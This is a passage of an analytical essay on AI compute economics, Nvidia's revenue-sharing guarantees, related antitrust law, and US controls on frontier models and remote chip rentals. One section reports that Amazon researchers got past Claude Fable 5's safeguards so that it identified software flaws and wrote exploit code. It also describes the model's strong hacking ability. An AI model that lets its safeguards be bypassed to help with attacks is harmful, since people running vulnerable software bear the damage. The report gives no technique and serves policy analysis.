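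Neoclouds have good reason to ask for three-year contracts, because signed contracts make it easier for them to borrow, as they do for the builders of Europe's gigafactories. SpaceX also has income from rockets and satellite internet, so it can take the risk of a tenant leaving. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. SpaceX competes with the neoclouds and would gain from their failure, but if he is even partly right, small providers will find it harder to offer short contracts.

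Small buyers can still rent chips by the hour, but they pay more per hour and may find none available in a shortage, when buyers with long contracts have already taken most of the supply.

### Renting compared with owning

An example shows when buying makes sense. Suppose a modern chip costs $50,000, including its share of the servers and networking. It loses 35% of its value each year, financing costs 10% a year, and space, electricity and staff cost $0.60 an hour. The owner runs the chip all the time and then sells it.

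| Years of use before selling | Cost of owning, per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | $3.17 |
| 2 | $2.74 |
| 3 | $2.42 |
| 4 | $2.18 |

On these assumptions, buying costs less than Anthropic's original average of $5.27, even for a single year. But a chip used only half the time costs about twice as much per useful hour, and a buyer may have to wait for a data centre.

Now suppose the wait is a year, and each hour of use brings in either $8 or $5 of income. This is what a company would have left for each chip after three years, ignoring interest on the income:

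| Plan | Income of $8 an hour | Income of $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for three years at $5.27 | $72,000 | −$7,000 |
| Wait a year, then own for two | $92,000 | $40,000 |
| Rent for a year, then own for two | $116,000 | $37,000 |

If a company has plenty of paying customers, its best plan is to rent chips at a high price now and replace them later. Anthropic intends to do something similar, using long-term capacity from Anthropic Direct to replace short-term compute. A company whose income is only $5 an hour should wait, because it would lose money on every hour it rented.

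SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in October that new compute was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices. Under the same assumptions, a $50,000 chip would have to rent for more than $6.30 an hour to do that. Johnsen's claim is plausible if SpaceX was charging new customers more than Anthropic's original average, as Google's lease suggests, or building for less than $50,000 a chip.

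Owning becomes a worse choice if rental prices fall. If they drop to $2 per GPU-hour just as the company's own chips arrive, the company will pay $0.74 more per GPU-hour over the next two years than if it had kept renting. That is about $13,000 per chip, or $1.3 billion for 100,000 chips. A tenant able to leave on 90 days' notice could have moved to a cheaper supplier or asked SpaceX for a lower price.

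## Nvidia's revenue-sharing deals with cloud companies

In July 2026 Nvidia began a programme that helps small cloud companies borrow money to buy its chips. Nvidia promises to rent capacity that a company can't rent to anyone else, and it takes part of the company's income when business is good. By the end of July these promises totalled $36 billion. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some of the deals, and that staff had warned they could draw antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia replied that the programme was still in place.

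### How the programme works

Like the builders of Europe's gigafactories, a neocloud can borrow more easily once it has signed a long contract with a strong customer, but it may then have little computing capacity left to rent to start-ups. When Nvidia announced the programme, it wrote that even long-term commitments from emerging AI companies hadn't been enough to secure financing.

Vendor finance is the general name for a seller helping its customers to pay. It often takes the form of a loan. Nvidia offers a guarantee instead, which works like this:

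1. Nvidia and the cloud company agree on a base hourly rate that should cover the company's costs, including staff, the data centre and the falling value of the chips.
2. Nvidia commits to pay for part of the site's capacity if nobody else rents it, typically for six years.
3. The company shows this commitment to lenders, who make their own decision about the loan. It then buys the chips from Nvidia.
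4. The company looks for customers. It can take capacity back from Nvidia whenever someone else will pay more, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the chips.
5. If the chips earn more than the base rate, Nvidia takes a share of the excess.

In its August filing to the US securities regulator, Nvidia (2026) disclosed the six-year term and its right to take back capacity. Mint's *Nvidia pauses revenue-sharing deals with AI cloud companies* gives the base rate and Nvidia's share, reportedly 50%, from the Journal's unnamed sources. TNW's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026) noted that Nvidia itself had never disclosed the percentages.

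The first two companies to join were Sharon AI, an Australian neocloud that planned to install up to 40,000 GPUs, and Firmus, which is building a site in Indonesia for up to 170,000. Nvidia had given similar help in September 2025, when it backed $6.3 billion of capacity at CoreWeave.

### What each side earns

Suppose the base rate is $3 per GPU-hour, Nvidia's guarantee covers every hour, and the cloud company's costs are also $3 per GPU-hour. If the chips rent for $5, the excess is $2 and each side gets $1. If the price falls to $2, Nvidia pays the missing $1.

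| Rental price per GPU-hour | Nvidia receives or pays | Company's profit | Company's profit without the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Receives $1 | $1 | $2 |
| $4 | Receives $0.50 | $0.50 | $1 |
| $3 | Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| $2 | Pays $1 | $0 | −$1 |
| No customer | Pays $3 and can use the chip | $0 | −$3 |

The cloud company gives Nvidia half of its profit when rental prices are high, and Nvidia covers its losses when they are low. With 10,000 chips running all year, each side would make about $88 million at a price of $5 per chip-hour. At $2, Nvidia would pay the cloud company about $88 million.

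Real guarantees cover only part of a site. If Nvidia covered half, the cloud company would still lose $1 an hour on the other half at a price of $2, but it would keep the whole $2 profit there at a price of $5. The outcome also depends on whether the guarantee applies to each hour separately or to the site's total income. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* gives the example of a site where Nvidia guarantees 30% of capacity. If other customers rent 80% and income passes the minimum, Nvidia pays nothing and takes its share. If they rent only 20%, Nvidia has to make up the shortfall.

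The invented price of $3 per GPU-hour is plausible. TNW reports that Firmus expected $25–30 billion of committed customer spending over six years, which works out to $2.80–$3.36 per GPU-hour if all 170,000 chips ran the whole time. At $3, Nvidia's $36 billion would rent about 228,000 GPUs for six years, slightly more than Anthropic leased at Colossus 1.

### What the guarantee could cost Nvidia

Six years is a long time to guarantee the price of a chip that newer ones will soon outperform. Suppose the cloud company pays Nvidia $40,000 per GPU, including networking. At the 75% gross margin Nvidia reported for the quarter to July, $30,000 of that is profit before research and other overheads. A chip running continuously for six years provides 52,560 hours, so over the life of the contract Nvidia would make or lose roughly these amounts on each one:

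| Rental price | Revenue share or guarantee | Including profit on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| $5 for six years | +$53,000 | +$83,000 |
| $5 for three years, then $2 | $0 | +$30,000 |
| $5 for one year, then $2 | −$35,000 | −$5,000 |
| $2 for six years | −$53,000 | −$23,000 |

An early fall in prices could therefore cost Nvidia more than it made by selling the chip. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, argued in the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company's risk in supporting AI developers is limited because other customers can use the same chips. That helps if one cloud company fails, but much less if the whole market has too many chips. Nvidia would then have to honour many guarantees at once, just as sales of new chips were falling.

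Telephone equipment makers ran into this problem around 2000. Lucent, for example, lent heavily to new telephone companies so they could buy its equipment. When some of them went bankrupt, Lucent lost both the loans and the customers.

The $36 billion wouldn't endanger Nvidia by itself. It comes to $6 billion a year over six years, and Nvidia made a net profit of $59.7 billion in the quarter to July alone. But Nvidia has made much larger commitments elsewhere. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a data centre campus in Ohio. The guarantee comes into force in stages as the buildings open, and ends early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating.

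Critics call such arrangements circular financing because Nvidia supports customers whose orders it then counts as sales. Kress acknowledged the criticism and said that demand for AI is real and growing quickly. She expected AI laboratories that need Nvidia's financial support to account for about a quarter of its business the following year. Even if all of them pay, investors will find it harder to tell how many chips customers would have bought without Nvidia's help.

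### The dispute over tenants

According to the Journal, Nvidia told some cloud companies that they could rent the chips only to customers it had approved. It also preferred several small AI companies to one large tenant. Some cloud companies objected that they should be free to choose their own customers. Nvidia employees told current and potential customers that the programme might attract antitrust scrutiny, and that it was a sensitive issue how far Nvidia could dictate the way its customers do business.

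The Journal reported on 27 August that the pause had begun the previous week, but its reporters couldn't establish the precise reason. Nvidia's spokeswoman said that the revenue-sharing model "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware called this a denial, though her statement doesn't rule out that Nvidia paused individual deals. On 26 August, after the pause had reportedly begun, Kress was still promoting the programme to investors.

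By late October Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds had fallen from $36 billion to $32 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Nvidia may not have cancelled anything, since the commitments also shrink when other customers use the chips. But if customers used the chips at a steady rate over six years, the commitments would fall by only $1.5 billion a quarter, and the Firmus site isn't due to open until 2027 or 2028. Libnanews' *Nvidia* reports that Nvidia may reduce or cancel commitments if a company doesn't get its funding or install its equipment. Nvidia can't have signed many new deals that quarter unless it also shed many old ones.

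Kress told investors in November that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in supporting neoclouds. She was also interim chief executive at the time, because Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, had left. Nolan (2026), in *The AI industry's favorite lender is back in business*, reported that investors had worried for nearly two weeks that Nvidia's support would end, and that Huang's return on 23 November calmed them. Nvidia doesn't seem to have said since then whether it has resumed the paused deals or still wants to approve tenants.

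### The case for the programme

The programme could help companies that lenders would otherwise refuse. A neocloud with a guarantee can build first and then rent to many small customers, instead of promising the whole site to one large company. This could help start-ups that can't sign a three-year contract and give customers an alternative to the hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI compute.

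Nvidia has its own reasons for wanting these deals, since Google, Amazon and other hyperscalers design chips that compete with Nvidia's, while most neoclouds don't. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, argues in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that Nvidia would strengthen the hyperscalers' bargaining position by cutting its support for neoclouds. Tunguz notes that the share of Nvidia's data centre sales going to customers other than hyperscalers fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in the quarter to October.

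That small drop is weak evidence, partly because the category also includes manufacturers and other businesses. Still, Kress had predicted in August that these customers would drive most of the quarter's growth, but their purchases rose by about $7 billion while the hyperscalers' rose by $11 billion. Tighter financing may have contributed, as may the delivery timing of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips.

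However, the programme can't add much compute during a shortage. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until at least early 2028, so many of the chips it sells to a neocloud would otherwise have gone to someone else. For now, the programme mostly changes who owns the chips and who can rent them. It could increase total compute later if the guarantees persuade investors to fund data centres that would otherwise not be built.

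It is also reasonable for a guarantor to have some control over tenants. If one tenant rents a whole site and goes bankrupt, Nvidia may have to pay for all the capacity it guaranteed, whereas losing one of ten tenants would cost it much less. A company guaranteed $3 an hour also has little reason to check whether its tenants can pay, or to bargain for $2.50 instead of $2.

### The case against

Nvidia could use its approval to protect its chip business. It might turn away a tenant that is designing a competing chip, or reward one that promises to use only Nvidia's. In July, Nvidia also held equity investments worth $99 billion, some of them in AI companies that rent compute, so it has a reason to favour those companies. National Compute's backers have the same conflict of interest, but Nvidia supplies most of the industry.

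Kress told investors in August that Nvidia doesn't own a cloud and is "a neutral partner" to neoclouds and governments. Neutrality is hard to reconcile with a right to choose their customers. Even if Nvidia never refused anyone for a bad reason, a start-up that depends on its approval might hesitate to try a competitor's chips.

The charge that Nvidia collects rent twice is partly right. Kress herself said "we get paid twice", first for the hardware and then from rental income. In the example, the $3 base rate already covers the cost of the chip, including Nvidia's large margin. At a rental price of $5, the extra $2 is a scarcity rent that would normally go to the chip's owner, and Nvidia takes half of it.

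But in exchange for the second payment, Nvidia has to pay when prices fall. If prices of $5 and $2 were equally likely, its expected gain from the revenue share and guarantee together would be zero. Nvidia could have raised the price of the chip instead, although a neocloud that already struggles to borrow would find that harder to accept. The revenue share looks more like rent-seeking if Nvidia can also keep compute scarce.

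The guarantee might give Nvidia a way to do that in a glut. If the market price falls to $2, a cloud company will prefer to rent its chips to Nvidia at $3 than to a customer at $2. Nvidia could sublet the chips at the market price, in which case customers would lose nothing. If it kept them for its own research, everyone else would have less compute, and rental prices would fall more slowly. At $36 billion, the programme is probably too small to have much effect on the world price, but it could matter in a region with few data centres.

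Nvidia could answer much of this criticism by publishing its rules for tenants. It could require a minimum credit rating and limit any one tenant to, for example, a quarter of the guaranteed capacity. The cloud company would then choose among the tenants that qualified, and Nvidia would have most of the protection it needs as a guarantor.

### Conditions on a sale

Competition law generally lets a company choose its customers, but a dominant supplier faces closer scrutiny when it restricts what customers do with the goods they have bought.

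Exclusive dealing usually means a buyer agrees not to buy from the seller's competitors. In the United States, such a contract can be illegal if it closes off a substantial part of the market. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), an electricity company had agreed to buy all the coal for a power station from one supplier for 20 years. The Supreme Court allowed the contract because it covered less than 1% of the coal in the relevant market.

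The reported terms of the neocloud programme restrict tenants, but nothing public suggests that they ban other companies' chips. The OpenAI campus in Ohio is closer to exclusive dealing. In return for Nvidia's guarantee, the site will host only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions, under 20-year leases. The first phase covers 4.25 gigawatts, more than twice OpenAI's total use at the end of 2025. A court would consider how much of the market remained open to AMD, Google and other chip makers, counting any similar agreements Nvidia had made.

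American courts also weigh the benefits and harms of restrictions on resale. *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977) concerned Sylvania's limits on where retailers could sell its televisions. The Supreme Court recognised that these limits might reduce competition between Sylvania's retailers but help the brand compete with others. Nvidia could similarly argue that its deals help neoclouds compete with hyperscalers. But Sylvania had only a small share of the television market, so its customers could easily switch to another brand.

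Australian law may also matter, since Sharon AI and Firmus originated in Australia. It expressly defines exclusive dealing to include supplying goods on condition that the buyer doesn't resupply them to particular people. This is generally illegal only if it substantially lessens competition.

TNW reported in late August that no regulator had opened an inquiry into the programme, and none seems to have been announced since.

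### Why courts seldom order access

A start-up that Nvidia rejected might ask a court to order the cloud company to give it access. It would usually invoke the essential facilities doctrine, which holds that a company controlling something its competitors can't do without must sometimes share it.

The doctrine goes back to *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). A group of railways controlled the bridges and terminals that trains needed to cross the Mississippi at St Louis. Competing railways couldn't practically build their own. The Supreme Court ordered the group to admit other railways on fair terms and to let those that stayed outside use the facilities on equal terms.

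American courts have since become much more reluctant to order sharing. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of AT&T complained that Verizon, which owned New York's local telephone network, had served competitors badly. A telecommunications law already required Verizon to share the network, but the Supreme Court held that the customer had no separate antitrust claim. It gave three main reasons:

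- Companies may invest less if they have to share what they build, and their competitors may not bother to build anything.
- Courts are badly suited to setting prices and supervising the terms of access every day.
- Forcing competitors to negotiate with one another can help them to collude.

The Court added that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine, but it didn't reject the doctrine. It also said that charging monopoly prices isn't illegal in itself, so Nvidia's second payment wouldn't break American antitrust law just because it was large.

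European law leaves a little more room for requiring access. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery service. The European Court of Justice ruled that a refusal would be illegal only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the publisher, had no objective justification, and concerned an indispensable service. The service wasn't indispensable, because the publisher could still use the post, shops and kiosks. The publisher also couldn't rely on being too small to afford its own delivery network. It had to show that a second network wouldn't be economically viable even for a newspaper as large as the competitor's.

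A rejected start-up would probably fail this test, since it could rent from another cloud company or use Google's chips. It also isn't really Nvidia's competitor. A complaint about the conditions Nvidia attaches to its deals would be stronger, because in *Slovak Telekom* (2021) the European court held that *Bronner*'s strict test doesn't apply when a dominant company grants access but on unfair terms.

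A court that ordered access to a data centre with no spare capacity would also have to decide whose work should wait, and at what price.

### Inquiries into cloud companies and AI

Competition authorities can study a whole market without waiting for someone to sue. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity or rights to a share of revenue, and some rights to be consulted. The AI developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

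The FTC's staff worried that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and for OpenAI and Anthropic to change suppliers. The cloud companies could also learn sensitive information about developers whose models competed with their own. Nvidia's programme could raise similar concerns, because a supplier that approves tenants may learn which start-ups are planning to expand. But the FTC's report was a study and didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law. The FTC doesn't seem to have since brought a case against any of the three partnerships.

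The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an inquiry into cloud services in July 2025. The inquiry group found that competition wasn't working well. Customers rarely changed providers, partly because of technical obstacles and fees for moving data out, and Microsoft's software licences put competing clouds at a disadvantage. The group recommended that the CMA investigate whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose rules on each company. The CMA said it would consider this early in 2026, and neither company appears to have received that status yet.

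Both inquiries focused on the hyperscalers. Rules that made it easier to leave a hyperscaler would help neoclouds find customers, but wouldn't stop Nvidia from deciding which customers a neocloud could accept.

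## Governments deciding who may use a model or rent a chip

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only just over 50 organisations access to its newest model, because the model was unusually good at finding ways to break into computers. In June the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched both off for all users. Since 19 November, companies have needed an American licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

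### Anthropic's limited release

The model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Within a few weeks Anthropic had used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon, possibly to people who would use them for attacks, and wanted the makers of important software to fix their flaws first.

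Eleven outside organisations, all American, joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that it didn't name. Its only published criterion was that they "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply through a separate programme, but ordinary subscribers and most business customers could not get access. A hospital that runs critical software but doesn't write any would apparently have had to wait for its suppliers' fixes.

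Anthropic promised these organisations up to $100 million in free credits. After the credits ran out, the organisations would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

A shortage of compute could also explain the limited release. Anthropic was short of chips that spring, until it leased chips from SpaceX in May. A company in that position might hold back an expensive model and give safety as the reason. The limited release used little capacity, since $100 million is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter.

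In its next release, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block dangerous requests. A token should cost about the same to produce with either, so a shortage of compute can't explain why Anthropic sold one widely and restricted the other. The shortage may still have influenced the decision in April, before the new chips arrived.

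Anthropic has since extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and since October security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar scheme for life scientists and gives a starting price of $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price in April.

### From voluntary tests to an export ban

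The White House was working on its own plan for powerful models. Lawfare reported that the White House had invited technology executives to watch President Trump sign an executive order, then cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly objected by telephone. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model before its release. On 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a version that allowed up to 30 days.

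CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that the order makes this early access voluntary and rules out a licensing requirement. Federal agencies would write classified tests to identify models with advanced hacking skills. Sacks said that the order was meant for models that are a big jump in ability, such as Mythos, and that developers wouldn't have to submit every new version.

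Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power and ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

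The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government doesn't seem to have published any evidence against it.

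Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, but many foreign organisations that had been using Mythos were still waiting for access.

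OpenAI also limited a release under pressure from the administration, confirming on 26 June that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (RANE, 2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default". The restricted phase lasted two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

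### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Think tanks with quite different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as compulsory approval in practice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

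No law requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model. But a developer that refuses the voluntary tests now knows that the government can stop its sales with a letter. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives thought skipping the review would be risky. The voluntary tests differ little from a licence for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the companies most likely to be affected.

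In some ways a licence would be better for developers. An agency that grants licences normally publishes its requirements, decides by a deadline and gives reasons when it refuses. The administration finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner still couldn't establish which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether a developer can also share an unreleased model with other governments.

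Ramkumar also reported that the framework exempts American open-weight models. A developer could therefore publish weights without any government test, even though it can't recall them later.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

American rules have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies responded by renting chips in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a rule to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when a deal meets four conditions:

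- It involves advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, that fall under American export rules.
- The chips will be in a data centre that provides compute to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo. These include China, Russia and Iran.
- The compute exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance".
- The company supplying or transferring the chips knows about this use, or is aware that it is highly probable.

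To find a chip's total processing performance, multiply its peak speed, in trillions of calculations per second, by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, so its score is 15,832. The limit is then

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

Renting that many GPUs for a year would cost about $16 million at the March price of $2.35 per GPU-hour. In 90 days at 40% of their top training speed, they could train a model of about 140 billion parameters, assuming the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. That is a substantial model, but OpenAI was using about 2,300 times as many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

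The limit applies to a single data centre or several that share work as one system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to check whether the Bureau would count them together. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers without anyone needing a licence. This wouldn't help much with a large training run, because the company would have to connect the sites, which might then count as one. Renting this way could work well for inference, because each site could run its own copy of the model.

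The Bureau will decide applications case by case. Data centres that already rent more than the limit to these companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Otherwise the Bureau may restrict what chips they can buy. Compute for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, needs no licence. However, Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes that companies must report when they use this exception.

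The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. Firmus, the Australian company whose Indonesian site Nvidia agreed to support, would therefore probably need a licence for its chips.

### What a cloud company must check

Suppose a start-up in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 H100s from a data centre in Japan. The operator has to trace the start-up's ownership up to its ultimate parent company. If that parent is in Shanghai, the deal needs a licence.

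A start-up with a Singaporean parent may still fall under the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for companies in the restricted countries. The operator therefore has to ask what the start-up will do with the chips as well as who owns it.

A data-centre operator may not need a licence to rent 500 H100s to a start-up with a Chinese parent. It would need one if the start-up later asked for 1,000, even if the chips were already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule when their use changes. Operators therefore need to check customers again when their use changes, as well as when they open an account.

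Chip suppliers have to check the data centres in turn. They must ask how an operator screens its customers, keep records of the answers and warn the operator that a later change of use may need a licence. If the operator won't answer, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead, or the Bureau will presume that the supplier knew about a forbidden use. Nvidia reportedly wanted to approve some neoclouds' tenants, and the rule also gives it a legal reason to ask who those tenants are.

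Nvidia had already begun limiting these rentals. A week before the Bureau released the rule, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's overseas partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. A customer who was refused might not know whether the reason was company policy or the law.

Moonshot depends on rented chips in other countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. It may not lose all access, because rentals below the limit remain legal and the Bureau could still grant licences for larger ones.

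### Taking access back

Every question to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can refuse it or add a new filter, as Anthropic did in June. Operators who rent out chips have similar control, because they run the machines and the customer has only a login. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run them on a computer the developer doesn't know about.

| What the user has | What others can still stop | What they can't get back |
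|---|---|---|
| An account on a hosted model | All further use | Answers the model has already given |
| Rented chips | All further computing | Models the user has already trained and copied |
| Chips bought and installed abroad | New chips, spare parts and support | The chips themselves |
| Downloaded weights | Downloads from the original site | Copies that people have already saved |

Revoking access, even to a hosted model, does not take back what users have already gained from it. A hacker who used Fable to find a flaw on 11 June still knew about the flaw on 13 June. Similarly, a Chinese laboratory that finishes training a model on rented chips in January can keep using that model after the chip provider cuts off the laboratory's access in February.

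The American government has less direct control over chips that a foreign company owns, because it can't switch them off. But the owner will want newer chips in a few years, so the threat of future export restrictions is strong. Model weights, by contrast, don't wear out, and their users need nothing more from the developer.

The November rule fits this pattern, though probably by accident. It tightens control over rented chips and formally ends a never-enforced plan to license exports of the most advanced closed model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists this among the rule's main changes.

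### Time to fix software

The best argument for restricting a model like Mythos is that defenders need a head start. Suppose a software company learns of 600 serious flaws and can fix ten a day. If attackers get an equally good model after 30 days, 300 flaws are still unfixed, whereas after 90 days the company has fixed them all, although its customers still have to install the updates.

Defenders do seem to have used the time. In the months after Mythos Preview's limited release, Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By the model's own estimate, it found 6,202 serious flaws. That count will include some false alarms, and the real flaws still have to be fixed. Volunteers who receive hundreds of reports may take much longer to fix them than Apple or Microsoft would.

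The June ban is harder to defend on these grounds because it sorted users by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a French hospital's security team lost access. The government may have chosen this approach because export controls, which apply to foreigners, were the quickest power available.

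The Bureau justifies its chip rule on military grounds, warning that rented compute could train models that help with weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. Controlling chips is sensible because nobody can copy them. But the rule also restricts Chinese companies with ordinary commercial aims, unless the Bureau approves them through its case-by-case review.

### Costs for outsiders and allies

De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release, but objects to secret criteria. The United States has long published the technical limits in its export rules, such as the strength of encryption, while keeping the government's own tests classified. The November rule's limit for chips is also public, and anyone can work out what 12 million units of processing performance means. De Mooy argues that officials could likewise publish which abilities trigger a review of a model.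 A published list might show attackers what worries the government most, but a general description would reveal little that Anthropic hasn't already announced.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early access to Mythos could help them improve those products before smaller competitors could. The companies on the government's list for GPT-5.6 had a similar advantage for two weeks. Places on such lists are worth money, so businesses have a reason to lobby for them, much as Krueger's importers did for licences. There seems to be no public evidence of improper influence. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work, which would reduce the risk of favouritism.

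Allied countries learned in June that they could lose access without warning. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but the ban covered British users and everyone else outside the United States. A foreign bank or health service that builds its systems around an American model now has to plan for another ban. Fear of another ban has also encouraged some countries to consider building a model together.

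RANE warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell their models abroad. The ban on Fable probably did little such damage, since it lasted only 19 days and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Regular delays or bans would give customers a much better reason to switch.

### What a refused user can do

A security team that Anthropic turns down has few options, because American companies are mostly free to choose their customers. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a way to appeal its decisions about Mythos. The team can apply again, use Fable with its safeguards or try another developer's model.

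A user shut out by the government is in an even weaker position. In June the government wrote to Anthropic rather than to its customers, so the customers had no chance to object before losing access. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from most of the general law people use to challenge federal agencies in court. OpenAI's customers had even less to challenge, since the government had apparently only made a request.

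A constitutional claim might still succeed. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a state board that approved films had to decide quickly, get a prompt court ruling if it wanted to ban one, and prove its case there. Nobody knows whether American courts would treat a language model as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of weights should include free speech protections anyway. It is also unclear who besides the AI companies would have the right to sue, a question the policy analyst Dean Ball raises in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

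Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law that sets out a clear and fair process. It responded to the June order by changing its safeguards and promising the government earlier access to future models, instead of going to court. This probably got Fable back sooner than a lawsuit would have, but it left the legal questions unanswered.

If the Bureau plans to refuse a company's application for a chip licence, it normally tells the company why and allows 20 days for a reply. The company can appeal a refusal within 45 days, but the appeal goes to the head of the same agency.

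The November rule is also open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity. The Bureau had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests that it doubted it already had them. It now says that renting chips to Chinese companies through other countries has been illegal since 2023, a claim that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. A data centre that applies for a licence to continue such a rental may therefore be disclosing a past offence.

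Customers usually don't apply for the licence themselves. If a nervous operator rejects a Singaporean start-up because one small investor is Chinese, the start-up may have no government decision to appeal, even if the rule never required a licence. The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still fix this. It could require operators to give reasons for refusing a customer, and let that customer ask the Bureau for a ruling within, say, 30 days.

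## Open-weight models served by many hosts

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and published its weights eleven days later. Anyone may download and run the model, and 19 companies sell access to it on one online marketplace alone. Customers mostly pay for the chips that run the model, so Moonshot has to find other ways to recover what it spent on training.

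### From launch to download

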